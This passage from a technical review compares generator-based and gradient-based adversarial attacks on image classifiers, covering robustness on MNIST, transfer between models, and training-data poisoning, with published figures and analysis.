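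AdvGAN does not appear on the white-box leaderboard. If it had matched its 88.93% on the secret network, it would have led from November 2017 until May 2018, when a gradient attack with a carefully chosen target label reached 88.85%. It was probably a strong attack for its time. By 2020, PGD with more varied starting points had reached 88.13%. An 88.00% entry from August 2021 was still the best when the organisers closed the leaderboard in May 2022. No listed entry is identified as a trained generator.

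### Why restarts matter on this network

On the secret network, 50 restarts lowered the accuracy under 100-step PGD from 92.52% to 89.62%, which means that PGD fooled the network on 290 more digits. The network's first layer offers a possible explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust networks used only 3 of the layer's 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

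max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel value x, where α and β are constants. Its output is zero until αx exceeds β, so it works as a threshold. Below the threshold, its gradient is zero too.

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0.3. A black pixel can rise from 0 to at most 0.3, so no permitted change activates the filter. A white pixel can fall from 1 only to 0.7, so the filter stays active and gives PGD a gradient. A dark grey pixel at 0.15 can rise to 0.45, past the threshold, but the filter is inactive at the pixel's original value and gives PGD no gradient there.

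A random start within the budget puts this grey pixel above the threshold one time in four. If an adversarial example required three such pixels to start above it, a single run would succeed one time in 64, and at least one of 50 runs would succeed about 54% of the time. In this made-up case, restarts could find changes that a single run misses.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also found threshold filters in a robust MNIST network, but noted that gradient masking doesn't appear to hinder L-infinity PGD there. They described the loss as "smooth (albeit flat)", because most MNIST pixels are black and cannot cross the threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 paper on defending against attacks under several norms at once, found no consistent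 relationship between the number of threshold filters and gradient masking.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few pictures and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Restarts can still help if the typical maximum for a digit lies close to the decision boundary, because a slightly higher loss can then be enough to change the label. The restarts changed the result for only 2.9% of the digits, which is consistent with the similar losses.

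### What Square Attack adds

Square Attack is a check on the gradient searches because it uses only the network's class scores. At each step it picks a square at a random position, shifts the pixels inside it towards one limit of the L-infinity bound, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

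Square Attack reduced the secret network's accuracy to 88.25%, which was 1.37 points lower than PGD with 50 restarts. Ordinary PGD had therefore missed at least 137 adversarial examples, which Square Attack found without using a generator or gradients. The best gradient attack of the time reduced accuracy to 88.13%, finding 12 more adversarial examples than Square Attack.

*Square Attack* reports 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million evaluations for a digit that resists the attack. By comparison, 50 restarts of 100-step PGD need 5,000 gradients. Avoiding gradients does not by itself make an attack strong, since SignHunter, another gradient-free attack, left the model's accuracy at 91.47%.

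The same type of network shows severe gradient masking when the budget limits the L2 norm instead. At an L2 budget of 2, PGD left 79.6% accuracy after one run and 59.8% after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. Tramèr and Boneh explain that an L2 attack can move a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there. Under the contest's L-infinity bound, gradient and gradient-free searches reached almost the same accuracy, so any masking was much less severe.

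The contest therefore supports the claim that a generator can beat FGSM and a single run of PGD. It provides no evidence that a generator beats PGD with many restarts. Later attacks without generators brought the classifier's accuracy below the figure reported for AdvGAN, though on a different network.

### How far the result generalises

MNIST is an unusual test because most pixels are almost black or almost white. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, at a cut-off of 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so both round back to their original values. The attacker can flip only the grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this rounding makes an ordinary network about as robust as the one trained by Mądry and colleagues. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network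 model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) likewise concludes that PGD training does little better than rounding. Rounding would work much less well on colour photographs, which contain many intermediate values.

The budget of 0.3 also suits this defence. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the network at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and the training worked only up to 0.3. At that budget the network correctly labelled 98.16% of clean digits and 91.14% of attacked ones. At 0.4 both figures fell to 11.35%, roughly what a network would get by giving every digit the same label. A contest at a larger budget would have needed a different defence, and the attacks might have ranked differently.

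The benefit of restarts depends on the defence as well as the dataset. For their robust CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues found no settings that lowered accuracy significantly below that of 20-step PGD. But *Square Attack* also tests logit squeezing, a defence that discourages large class scores. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, 100 restarts lowered its accuracy under PGD from 27.0% to 1.7%. On MNIST at 0.3, 10,000 restarts lowered it from 70.6% to 5.0%. A generator that lowered that MNIST network's accuracy to 30% would beat a single run of PGD by about 40 points, but it would miss many adversarial examples that PGD finds with 10,000 restarts.

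## Transfer experiments: attacking models the attacker has not seen

The main argument for using generators under a tight bound is that their perturbations may transfer better. A gradient attack fits each perturbation to the surrogate's response to one image, so the result may have little effect on the target model. A generator has to use the same weights on thousands of images, so it might rely on features that many models share.

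### Why a perturbation can fail on another model

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten steps of I-FGSM on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images, but the same altered images fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, Inception v3 17.7% and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5%. A single FGSM step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but fooled the other three networks more often than I-FGSM did, at 54.6%, 32.8% and 11.9% respectively. The extra steps of I-FGSM apparently exploited details of ResNet-50 that the other networks lack.

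A made-up linear example shows how a generator could avoid this. Suppose that raising one pixel by ε changes the surrogate's loss by (1 + v)ε. The 1 is the same for every image, but v is +2 for half the images and −2 for the rest. A gradient attack raises the pixel when 1 + v is positive and lowers it when 1 + v is negative, so it gains 3ε on the first half and ε on the second, or 2ε on average. A simple generator that always raises the pixel gains ε on average.

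Now suppose the target has the same common part, but its image-specific part is unrelated to the surrogate's. The gradient attack lowers the pixel as often as it raises it, so its average gain is zero, while the generator still gains ε. The result reverses if the models share the image-specific part but the surrogate's common part is unrelated to the target's.

| Average gain per pixel | On the surrogate | Target shares the common part | Target shares the image-specific part |
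|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 2ε | 0 | 2ε |
| Same perturbation for every image | ε | ε | 0 |

The argument for generators assumes that an attack which works across images also works across models. Training on many images doesn't guarantee this, because a surrogate can have a weakness that affects every image but that no other model shares. Using several surrogates is a more direct way to find features that models share, and gradient attacks can use several too, as the runner-up in the MNIST contest did.

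Targeted attacks are also harder to transfer because two models can rely on different parts of an image for the same label. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) attacked 200 images with VGG-16 as the surrogate and compared the models' attention maps for the target label, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's score for that label. On average, the surrogate's region covered only 37.8% of ResNet-50's region and 25.1% of Inception v3's. A gradient attack can therefore add features that raise the surrogate's score for "marmoset" in a part of the image that has little effect on the attacked model's score for that label.

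### AdvGAN with a copied model

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against classifiers whose gradients it never received. They sent images to the target classifier and used distillation to train a copy on its outputs, then used the copy as a surrogate in two ways.

In static distillation, the copy learns from ordinary images and stays fixed while the generator trains against it. In dynamic distillation, training alternates between two steps:

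1. The generator and discriminator train against the current copy.
2. The attacker sends the generator's latest altered images to the target, and the copy learns to match the target's outputs on these images as well as on the originals.

The second step corrects the copy in the part of the ε-box where the generator searches. Ordinary images give little information about that region, so a copy can match the target on all of them and still respond differently once they are perturbed.

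| Target classifier | Static copy | Dynamic copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 62.7 points |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 23.5 points |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% | 68.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% | 68.5 points |

Both versions use the same kind of generator, so the last column measures the gain from the extra queries and the updates to the copy. The gain was smallest on MNIST model C, probably because Xiao and colleagues used the same architecture for the copy as for model C.

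These figures don't measure the gain from using a generator instead of a gradient attack. Measuring it would require running PGD on the same dynamic copy with the same number of queries, and Xiao and colleagues don't report doing so. PGD could also supply the altered images for the second step.

The AdvGAN paper compared its method with gradient attacks but gave only AdvGAN access to queries. On MNIST, it generated examples on model A with FGSM and an optimisation attack, then tested them on defended versions of model B, while AdvGAN trained against a copy of model B. Against the version of model B trained with FGSM examples, AdvGAN succeeded on 11.5% of images, FGSM on 3.1% and the optimisation attack on 3.5%. AdvGAN's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10. Against the classifier trained with the iterative defence, it succeeded on 24.28% of images, and FGSM succeeded on 22.96% without queries.

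In the black-box attack of Xiao and colleagues, the generator gets its gradients only from a distilled copy of the target, so its perturbations still have to transfer to the target itself. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless describe the attack as independent of transferability. Dynamic distillation makes transfer easier by improving the copy.

### Generators designed to transfer

Later generators were designed to transfer without any queries to the target model. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used it to attack classifiers of ordinary photographs. The surrogate model, which they call a discriminator, is an ordinary classifier with fixed weights and does not judge whether an image is real. Projection keeps the generator's output within the L-infinity bound.

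Their main change is to the loss. Let a be the surrogate's class scores for the original image and a′ its scores for the altered one. The generator maximises the relativistic cross-entropy

CE(a′ − a, y)

instead of CE(a′, y). This loss is large when the correct label's score has fallen relative to its original value while other scores have risen.

The change matters most early in training. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that label. If the surrogate is 99% confident in the label, the gradient is only −0.01. With the relativistic loss, all the differences are still close to zero, so each of 1,000 labels has a probability of about 0.001 and the gradient is about −0.999. A generator averages its gradients over many images, so under ordinary cross-entropy, images that the surrogate labels correctly with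 high confidence contribute very little to training. A sign-based attack on one image doesn't have this problem because it ignores the gradient's overall size.

The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate (the share of labels changed) from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training data.

In a harder test, Naseer and colleagues used a chest X-ray classifier as the surrogate and trained the generator on comics. They then compared the generator's perturbations with random noise on ResNet-50.

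| Budget, in pixel steps | Random noise | Generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1% | 33.7% | 15.6 points |
| 16 | 25.8% | 51.8% | 26.0 points |
| 32 | 47.2% | 71.9% | 24.7 points |

The generator found patterns that transfer between very different tasks, but its advantage over noise was smallest under the tightest perturbation bound. Noise is also a weak baseline. Running PGD on the X-ray classifier would show how much of the advantage came from the generator and how much from the surrogate.

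Naseer and colleagues also compare their generator with attacks that optimise each image. They report an average increase of about 86% in fooling rate over the best earlier attack when perturbations made on Inception v3 were tested on adversarially trained models. That was a strong result in 2019, but it is little evidence of how the generator compares with later gradient attacks.

#### TTP and C-GSP

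The same group built a generator for targeted attacks, called TTP, in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021). Instead of only raising the score of a target label, TTP makes altered images produce the same pattern of surrogate outputs as real images of the target class. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_match + L_aug + L_sim

L_match uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the surrogate's outputs for altered images with its outputs for real images of the target class. L_aug makes the same comparison for images that the attacker transforms before the generator perturbs them. L_sim compares how similar neighbouring images are to one another, so that the altered images also reproduce the local structure of the target class.

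TTP trains its generator on 50,000 ImageNet images to alter and 1,300 images of the target class. An ordinary gradient attack does not use the information in the target-class images. Like the earliest targeted generators, TTP needs separate training for each target label and surrogate.

C-GSP reduces the training needed by taking the label as an extra input, as CAG does. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, note that a single generator can cover only a limited number of labels, and that its attacks get weaker as the number grows.

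#### LTP

LTP, short for "Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations", ignores the labels. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the generator maximises the distance

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

where φ is the output of an intermediate layer of the surrogate, again with projection to the budget. Such layers respond to edges, textures and object parts. If different classifiers use similar features, disrupting those features should transfer better than pushing one classifier's final scores past a boundary. This idea doesn't require a generator, since a gradient attack can maximise the same distance for each image.

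### More iterations and a different loss

Early gradient attacks did poorly at targeted transfer partly because researchers stopped them too soon. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team reports that ten-iteration attacks made on a single model usually reached the target label on that model but almost never on others. Such results made targeted transfer seem to require a generator or other special training.

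In *On Success and Simplicity* (2021), Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that these tests had underestimated gradient attacks. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they found that I-FGSM combined with simple transfer techniques could do well if it ran for enough iterations. They improved it further by replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss

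L = −Z_t(x + δ)

where Z_t is the surrogate's raw score for the target label, before conversion to a probability. The result was competitive with the best attacks of the time.

The logit loss keeps raising the target label's score even after the surrogate predicts that label. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to that score shrinks to 0.01 in size once the label's probability reaches 99%, while under the logit loss its size is always 1. The sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, but the two losses also give gradients with different directions, because cross-entropy lowers competing scores while the logit loss only raises the target's score. A higher target score on the surrogate leaves more room for error when another model classifies the image.

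Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, measured how the number of iterations affects this attack. They tested all twelve ordered pairs of four classifiers, using one classifier in each pair as the surrogate and the other as the target.

| Targeted success rate of the logit attack | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
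| Average of all twelve pairs | 8.4% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| Worst pair | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

A comparison that stopped at 20 iterations would have missed more than half the attack's success. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 iterations. But more iterations did not make the attack transfer well between every pair of classifiers, so a generator could still do better where the two differed greatly.

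### What happens when the budget is halved

Zeng and colleagues compared generators with stronger gradient attacks at budgets of 8 and 16 pixel steps. Every attack used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and was tested with ten target labels on a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-like images. They downloaded ten TTP generators from the original release and trained one C-GSP generator to cover all ten labels.

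The gradient attacks used four losses, momentum, and random changes to the image at each step. After the main search, each attack ran ten fine-tuning steps that strengthened features of the target class and weakened those of the original class. It then averaged the images from the later steps, giving more weight to the most recent ones. The table gives success rates for each target at both budgets.

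| Target and budget | Logit | Margin | SupHigh | Self-universality | TTP | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 16 | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.3% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Inception v3, 8 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| DenseNet-121, 16 | 78.8% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| DenseNet-121, 8 | 44.8% | 44.1% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 38.6% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, 16 | 75.2% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 57.0% |
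| VGG-16, 8 | 44.4% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 10.2% |
| Average, 16 | 59.1% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| Average, 8 | 30.6% | 30.6% | 33.0% | 31.5% | 29.5% | 6.3% |

At a budget of 16, TTP had the highest average, 4.0 points above the best gradient attack, but at 8 it was 3.5 points below the best gradient attack. When the budget fell from 16 to 8, C-GSP kept only 12% of its success rate, compared with 45% for TTP and 51% to 54% for the gradient attacks.

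According to Zeng and colleagues, the decline occurs because generators depend heavily on semantic patterns, meaning visible traces of the target object. If a generator has learned to draw parts of a bird over an image, those parts may need considerable contrast before another classifier recognises them. A gradient attack can adapt to a smaller bound by making less recognisable changes.

This explanation fits C-GSP much better than it fits TTP, which lost only a little more of its success rate than the gradient attacks did. TTP remained the best attack on Inception v3 at a budget of 8, though its success rate there was only 5.7%. Its higher average at 16 came entirely from Inception v3, since SupHigh did better on the other two networks.

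The test may also have disadvantaged the generators. A gradient attack starts a new search when the budget changes, but Zeng and colleagues do not say that they used generators trained for a budget of 8. A generator trained for 16 may rely on combinations of large and small changes that clipping to 8 distorts. For example, if it raises one pixel by 16 steps and its neighbour by 8, both rise by 8 after clipping, and the difference between the two changes disappears. Retraining TTP and C-GSP at a budget of 8 would show whether semantic patterns or this mismatch caused the loss.

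#### The second test

In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng and colleagues tried to solve the attention problem without a generator. They divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid, and at each step they attack the whole image together with nine separate blocks chosen at random, so that many parts of the image contain evidence for the target label. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this raised the overlap with ResNet-50's important region from 37.8% to 64.5%.

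They added this technique to six gradient attacks and compared the resulting attacks with the generators at a budget of 16, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Target | Cross-entropy | Logit | Margin | SupHigh | Self-universality | Clean feature mixup | TTP | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 15.1% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.0% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
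| DenseNet-121 | 63.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 83.1% | 93.7% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| VGG-16 | 58.8% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 75.4% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 23.6% | 35.8% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 36.7% | 59.3% | 44.6% | 34.4% |
| Average | 40.2% | 53.9% | 55.1% | 57.9% | 54.6% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 47.3% |

TTP beat five of the six gradient attacks on average, but clean feature mixup beat TTP by 15.7 points. Clean feature mixup mixes features of other images into the surrogate's calculations at each step, so the perturbation has to work despite the interference. Like a generator, it benefits from other images, but it optimises each perturbation separately.

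The two papers are not independent evidence about generators, because they share their first two authors and report identical scores for TTP and C-GSP on the three classifiers that appear in both. The second comparison covers only a budget of 16, so it provides no evidence about a tighter bound.

#### What this means for narrow spaces

If generators were especially suited to narrow spaces, their advantage should grow as the budget shrinks. In the test at two budgets, TTP's advantage disappeared at the smaller one and C-GSP did far worse. Naseer and colleagues' generator also had its smallest advantage over noise at the smallest budget. These results are evidence against the claim for generators trained at a larger budget, but they don't show what a generator could do if it were trained at the smaller budget from the start.

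A smaller L-infinity bound does not necessarily make the search easier for a generator. It rules out many perturbations, including strong patterns that several models respond to. An attacker might then have to rely on weaker effects that vary from image to image, and optimising each image separately should help most there. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

### The 2026 benchmark

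Wang and colleagues tested all their attacks under a common protocol, with 1,000 ImageNet-like images, a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Their averages cover eight ordinary classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences.

Their "gradient-based" category is narrower than usual, covering only attacks that change how the gradient is calculated or used. Attacks that transform the image before computing its gradient are in a separate category, although they also optimise each image. The table shows some of the untargeted results, including the best attack in each of these two categories. DiffPure is a defence that tries to remove perturbations with a diffusion model.

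| Attack | Type | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Gradient | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | Gradient | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Gradient | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | Gradient with transformations | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
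| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 79.8% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 41.2% | 45.3% | 52.2% |
| Cross-domain attack | Generator | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 75.1% |

LTP did better than 26 of the 27 attacks in the gradient category and 17 of the 19 that transform the image. A comparison with I-FGSM alone would have shown a 47-point advantage for LTP. But MEF, which looks for perturbations that remain damaging when they change slightly, had a higher average than LTP. OPS, which combines many random transformations with random changes to the perturbation, was ahead of LTP by 16 points.

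LTP fooled Inception v3 more often than MEF did, but it was 15 points behind MEF on ViT and 18 points behind on DiffPure. Features that one convolutional network shares with another may be less useful against a transformer or a defence that removes the perturbation.

The targeted results show a similar overlap between the two families. A generator called M3D averaged a success rate of 46.8%, compared with 29.9% for TTP. M3D trains against two surrogates and tries to reduce the largest disagreement between them, so it searches more directly than TTP for features that models share. It beat the gradient attacks Everywhere Attack (41.3%) and clean feature mixup (37.7%), but another gradient attack, L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, reached 56.6%.

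The logit attack averaged only 14.8%, but this may understate how well its examples transfer. Even after 300 iterations, it reached the target label on just 57.2% of images when tested on its own surrogate, so many of its examples had already failed before being transferred.

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks across categories "may be misleading" because an attacker can combine them, for example by using image transformations while training a generator. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and studying how well different techniques combine. They also found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, which suggests that the papers introducing the newer attacks used weak baselines.

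Several generators fooled other networks more often than ResNet-50, their supposed surrogate, which raises another question about whether the comparison is fair. GE-AdvGAN's fooling rate, for example, was 68.1% on ResNet-50 and 90.1% on VGG-16. That would be surprising if the generator had trained on ResNet-50, although poor training could also explain it. Small differences between the categories mean little until researchers confirm that every attack used the same surrogate.

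The attacks also used different amounts of computation, because some calculate many gradients in each iteration. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving the altered images in an ordinary image format before testing them, because this rounds the pixel values and an attack should still work after rounding.

### Searching a generative model's latent space

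A generative model can also help a gradient attack without being trained to attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

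The attack searches for a new latent code z for each image by minimising

−(average surrogate loss over random transformations) + λ · (average amount by which pixels exceed the budget)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. It takes 150 gradient steps. In each step it decodes the code, applies four random combinations of resizing and cropping, and sends the gradient back through the decoder. Every ten steps, it smooths the change to the code to remove small artifacts.

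The decoder tends to turn changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the image. Shaar and colleagues argue that these changes transfer better than fine noise because different architectures respond to them similarly and because resizing removes less of them. The argument for generators is similar, but here the shared patterns come from a model of natural images, and the attack still searches separately for each input.

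With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled nine classifiers at an average rate of 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier attack in the test. The gain was largest on ViT, where the success rate was 71.3% compared with 49.5%. Against five defences, the attack's average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier attack.

However, these figures do not measure success within an L-infinity bound of 16/255. The penalty discourages larger changes but does not forbid them, and the reported image quality shows that some images exceeded the limit. Quality here means PSNR, which falls as the average squared change to the pixels grows. If no pixel moves by more than 16 steps out of 255, PSNR cannot be lower than

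20 · log₁₀(255/16) = 24.05 decibels

The attack averaged 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps, so at least some of the altered images must lie outside the ε-box. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack gave 25.98 decibels, a typical change of about 13 steps, which leaves little of the budget for the attack.

The penalty had little effect. Before smoothing or random transformations, adding it lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 96.5% and raised PSNR from 19.87 to 20.24 decibels. Smoothing reduced the changes to the images much more, but it also weakened the attack.

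Shaar and colleagues avoided a strict limit because clipping and re-encoding the image during the search would disturb the latent code. An attacker could instead clip only the final image, without re-encoding it, and measure the success rate. That test would show how much of the improvement comes from better search directions and how much from the larger changes.

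## Experiments on training data corrupted within the same bound

An attacker can also alter the pictures on which someone else will train a classifier. The labels stay correct, each perturbation stays within the L-infinity budget, and the test pictures stay clean. The attack works if the model trained on the altered pictures, known as the victim, performs poorly on the clean ones. People who publish photographs may do this to keep others from training face recognition on them.

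For a training set of N pictures, the attacker solves

maximise over δ₁, …, δ_N: the average of L(f(x; θ*), y) over clean pictures (x, y)

where θ* are the weights that minimise the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker's objective depends on the outcome of another optimisation, the victim's training.

### Why a generator has more to offer here

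At test time, one backward pass gives the exact gradient for a picture, and the best perturbation for that picture doesn't depend on other pictures. But perturbations to training data jointly shape the victim's weights, so the effect of each depends on the rest. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that a single exact gradient step would require backpropagation through the victim's whole training run. On CIFAR-10, 60 passes through the data in batches of 64 take about 47,000 weight updates, and the attacker must choose 153.6 million pixel values.

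Updating a generator on one batch changes the perturbations on every picture. A generator also tends to give similar pictures similar perturbations, and a victim model can probably learn a recurring pattern more easily than 50,000 unrelated ones. Sharing one generator across pictures is still a disadvantage when they need different changes, but the case for a generator is stronger for corrupting training data than for attacks at test time.

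### *Learning to Confuse*

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built a generator for this task. It resembles an autoencoder, takes a picture as input and outputs a perturbation through ε · tanh. There is no discriminator. The generator trains against a classifier that stands in for the victim. Simply alternating updates between the two networks did not converge, so Feng and colleagues separated them:

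1. A classifier with fresh random weights trains on the altered pictures, while the attacker records its weights and the batch used at each update.
2. The attacker replays the record. At each point, the classifier takes one trial update on the altered pictures, and the generator's weights then change to raise the updated classifier's loss on the clean versions.
3. Both stages repeat, 500 times in the experiments.

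The gradient therefore passes through one weight update instead of the whole run. In a made-up example, a model with one weight θ has output θx and loss ½(θx − y)², and its only training input is x = 1 with y = 1. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, an update on the altered input 1 + δ gives θ = 0.5(1 + δ). The loss on the clean input is then 0.125 for δ = 0, 0.061 for δ = 0.3 and 0.211 for δ = −0.3, so the attacker should choose −0.3. FGSM on the starting model would find nothing, because at θ = 0 the output does not depend on the input.

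The approximation worked well, even though the perturbation that does the most harm after one update may not do the most harm after thousands. The table gives average test accuracy over ten repetitions.

| Dataset | Budget | Trained on clean pictures | Trained on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |

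The MNIST result is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the victim had learned to give wrong answers almost every time. The ImageNet result is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, but it is less reliable because there were only 100 test pictures and the standard deviation was 11 points. On MNIST, accuracy dropped suddenly once the budget exceeded 0.15.

Feng and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on the perturbations alone. The classifiers gave the correct label for 95.15% of the perturbations made from MNIST test digits and 72.98% of those made from CIFAR-10 test pictures. They had evidently learned to predict the label from the perturbation, which is absent from a clean picture. The attack also harmed random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks.

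These results show that a generator can corrupt training data within the bound, but not that it does so better than gradient methods. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to Confuse* (2019) noted that the paper reported no other approach as a baseline.

### Two ways of optimising the perturbations by gradient

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on each training picture instead of raising it as a gradient attack usually does. The victim model therefore learns little from the pictures. To make the noise, they alternate between ten training updates of a surrogate classifier and 20 steps of PGD, with the sign reversed, on every picture's perturbation, until the surrogate's error falls below 1%. In another version, all pictures of a class share one perturbation.

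Fowl and colleagues drop the two-level problem. They train a ResNet-18 on clean pictures, fix its weights, and run 250 steps of PGD against it on each training picture. The resulting adversarial examples, with their original labels, form the new training set. A class-targeted version moves all pictures of one class towards the same wrong class, for example dogs towards cats.

This attack never models the victim's training, but its success has a good explanation. A picture of a dog altered towards "cat" contains faint features that networks associate with cats, yet its label is still "dog". A victim that learns to associate those features with the label "dog" will later classify clean pictures of cats as dogs, and Fowl and colleagues found this pattern. Their victim correctly labelled 99.99% of the altered training pictures but only 6.16% of the clean originals. When they gave the altered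 pictures the labels that the surrogate assigned to them, a new victim reached between 75% and 79% accuracy on clean test pictures, depending on the form of the labels, compared with 6.25% under the original labels.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Fowl and colleagues compared the methods on randomly initialized ResNet-18 victims, at a budget of 8/255. The rows for FGSM, 50 steps and class targets come from their further experiments with the same type of victim and budget.

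| Change to the training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| FGSM examples | 76.35% |
| Autoencoder (*Learning to Confuse*) | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| PGD examples, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD examples, 250 steps, class-targeted | 7.25% |
| PGD examples, 250 steps, untargeted | 6.25% |

The generator is 45 points stronger than FGSM but 25 points weaker than PGD with 250 steps. As in the test-time experiments, comparing the generator only with a weak gradient method would have suggested that it outperforms gradient methods.

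The figures for the two earlier methods are close to the original ones. Huang and colleagues report 19.93% for ResNet-18 with a separate perturbation for each picture. Feng and colleagues report 28.77%, but they used a budget about 2% larger and a small network with five convolutional layers that reached only 77.28% even on clean pictures. The common test on ResNet-18 therefore gives a fairer comparison than the numbers in the original papers.

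The comparison favours PGD in two ways. First, its surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, whereas Feng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generator against the small network. But when Fowl and colleagues computed the PGD examples on other architectures, the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy was still only 9.7% to 18.5%. Second, Fowl and colleagues say their untargeted figures come from one of their better altered datasets, because results vary with the random start. The class-targeted attack is more stable, and its victim accuracy of 7.25% gives the same ranking.

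Even at 4/255, half the autoencoder's bound, class-targeted PGD reduced the victim's accuracy to 23.79%, lower than the autoencoder did. But this comparison tests only one generator, from 2019, and a newer one might do better.

#### A disagreement about adversarial examples

Huang and colleagues had also tried adversarial examples as training data and found that making a separate one for each picture did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 steps of PGD, which may explain part of the difference from Fowl and colleagues' results. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, the victim's accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Another possible reason is the instability of untargeted attacks. Augmenting the pictures during the attack changed the results by only about one point, so it does not explain the difference.

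*Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) found that a leading error-maximising attack was seven times less effective if the victim's training stopped at epoch 8. The paper recommends reporting the highest accuracy reached during training, because a victim with some clean pictures could notice the peak and stop there. It also found that stronger, more transferable adversarial attacks do not make stronger corruptions of training data.

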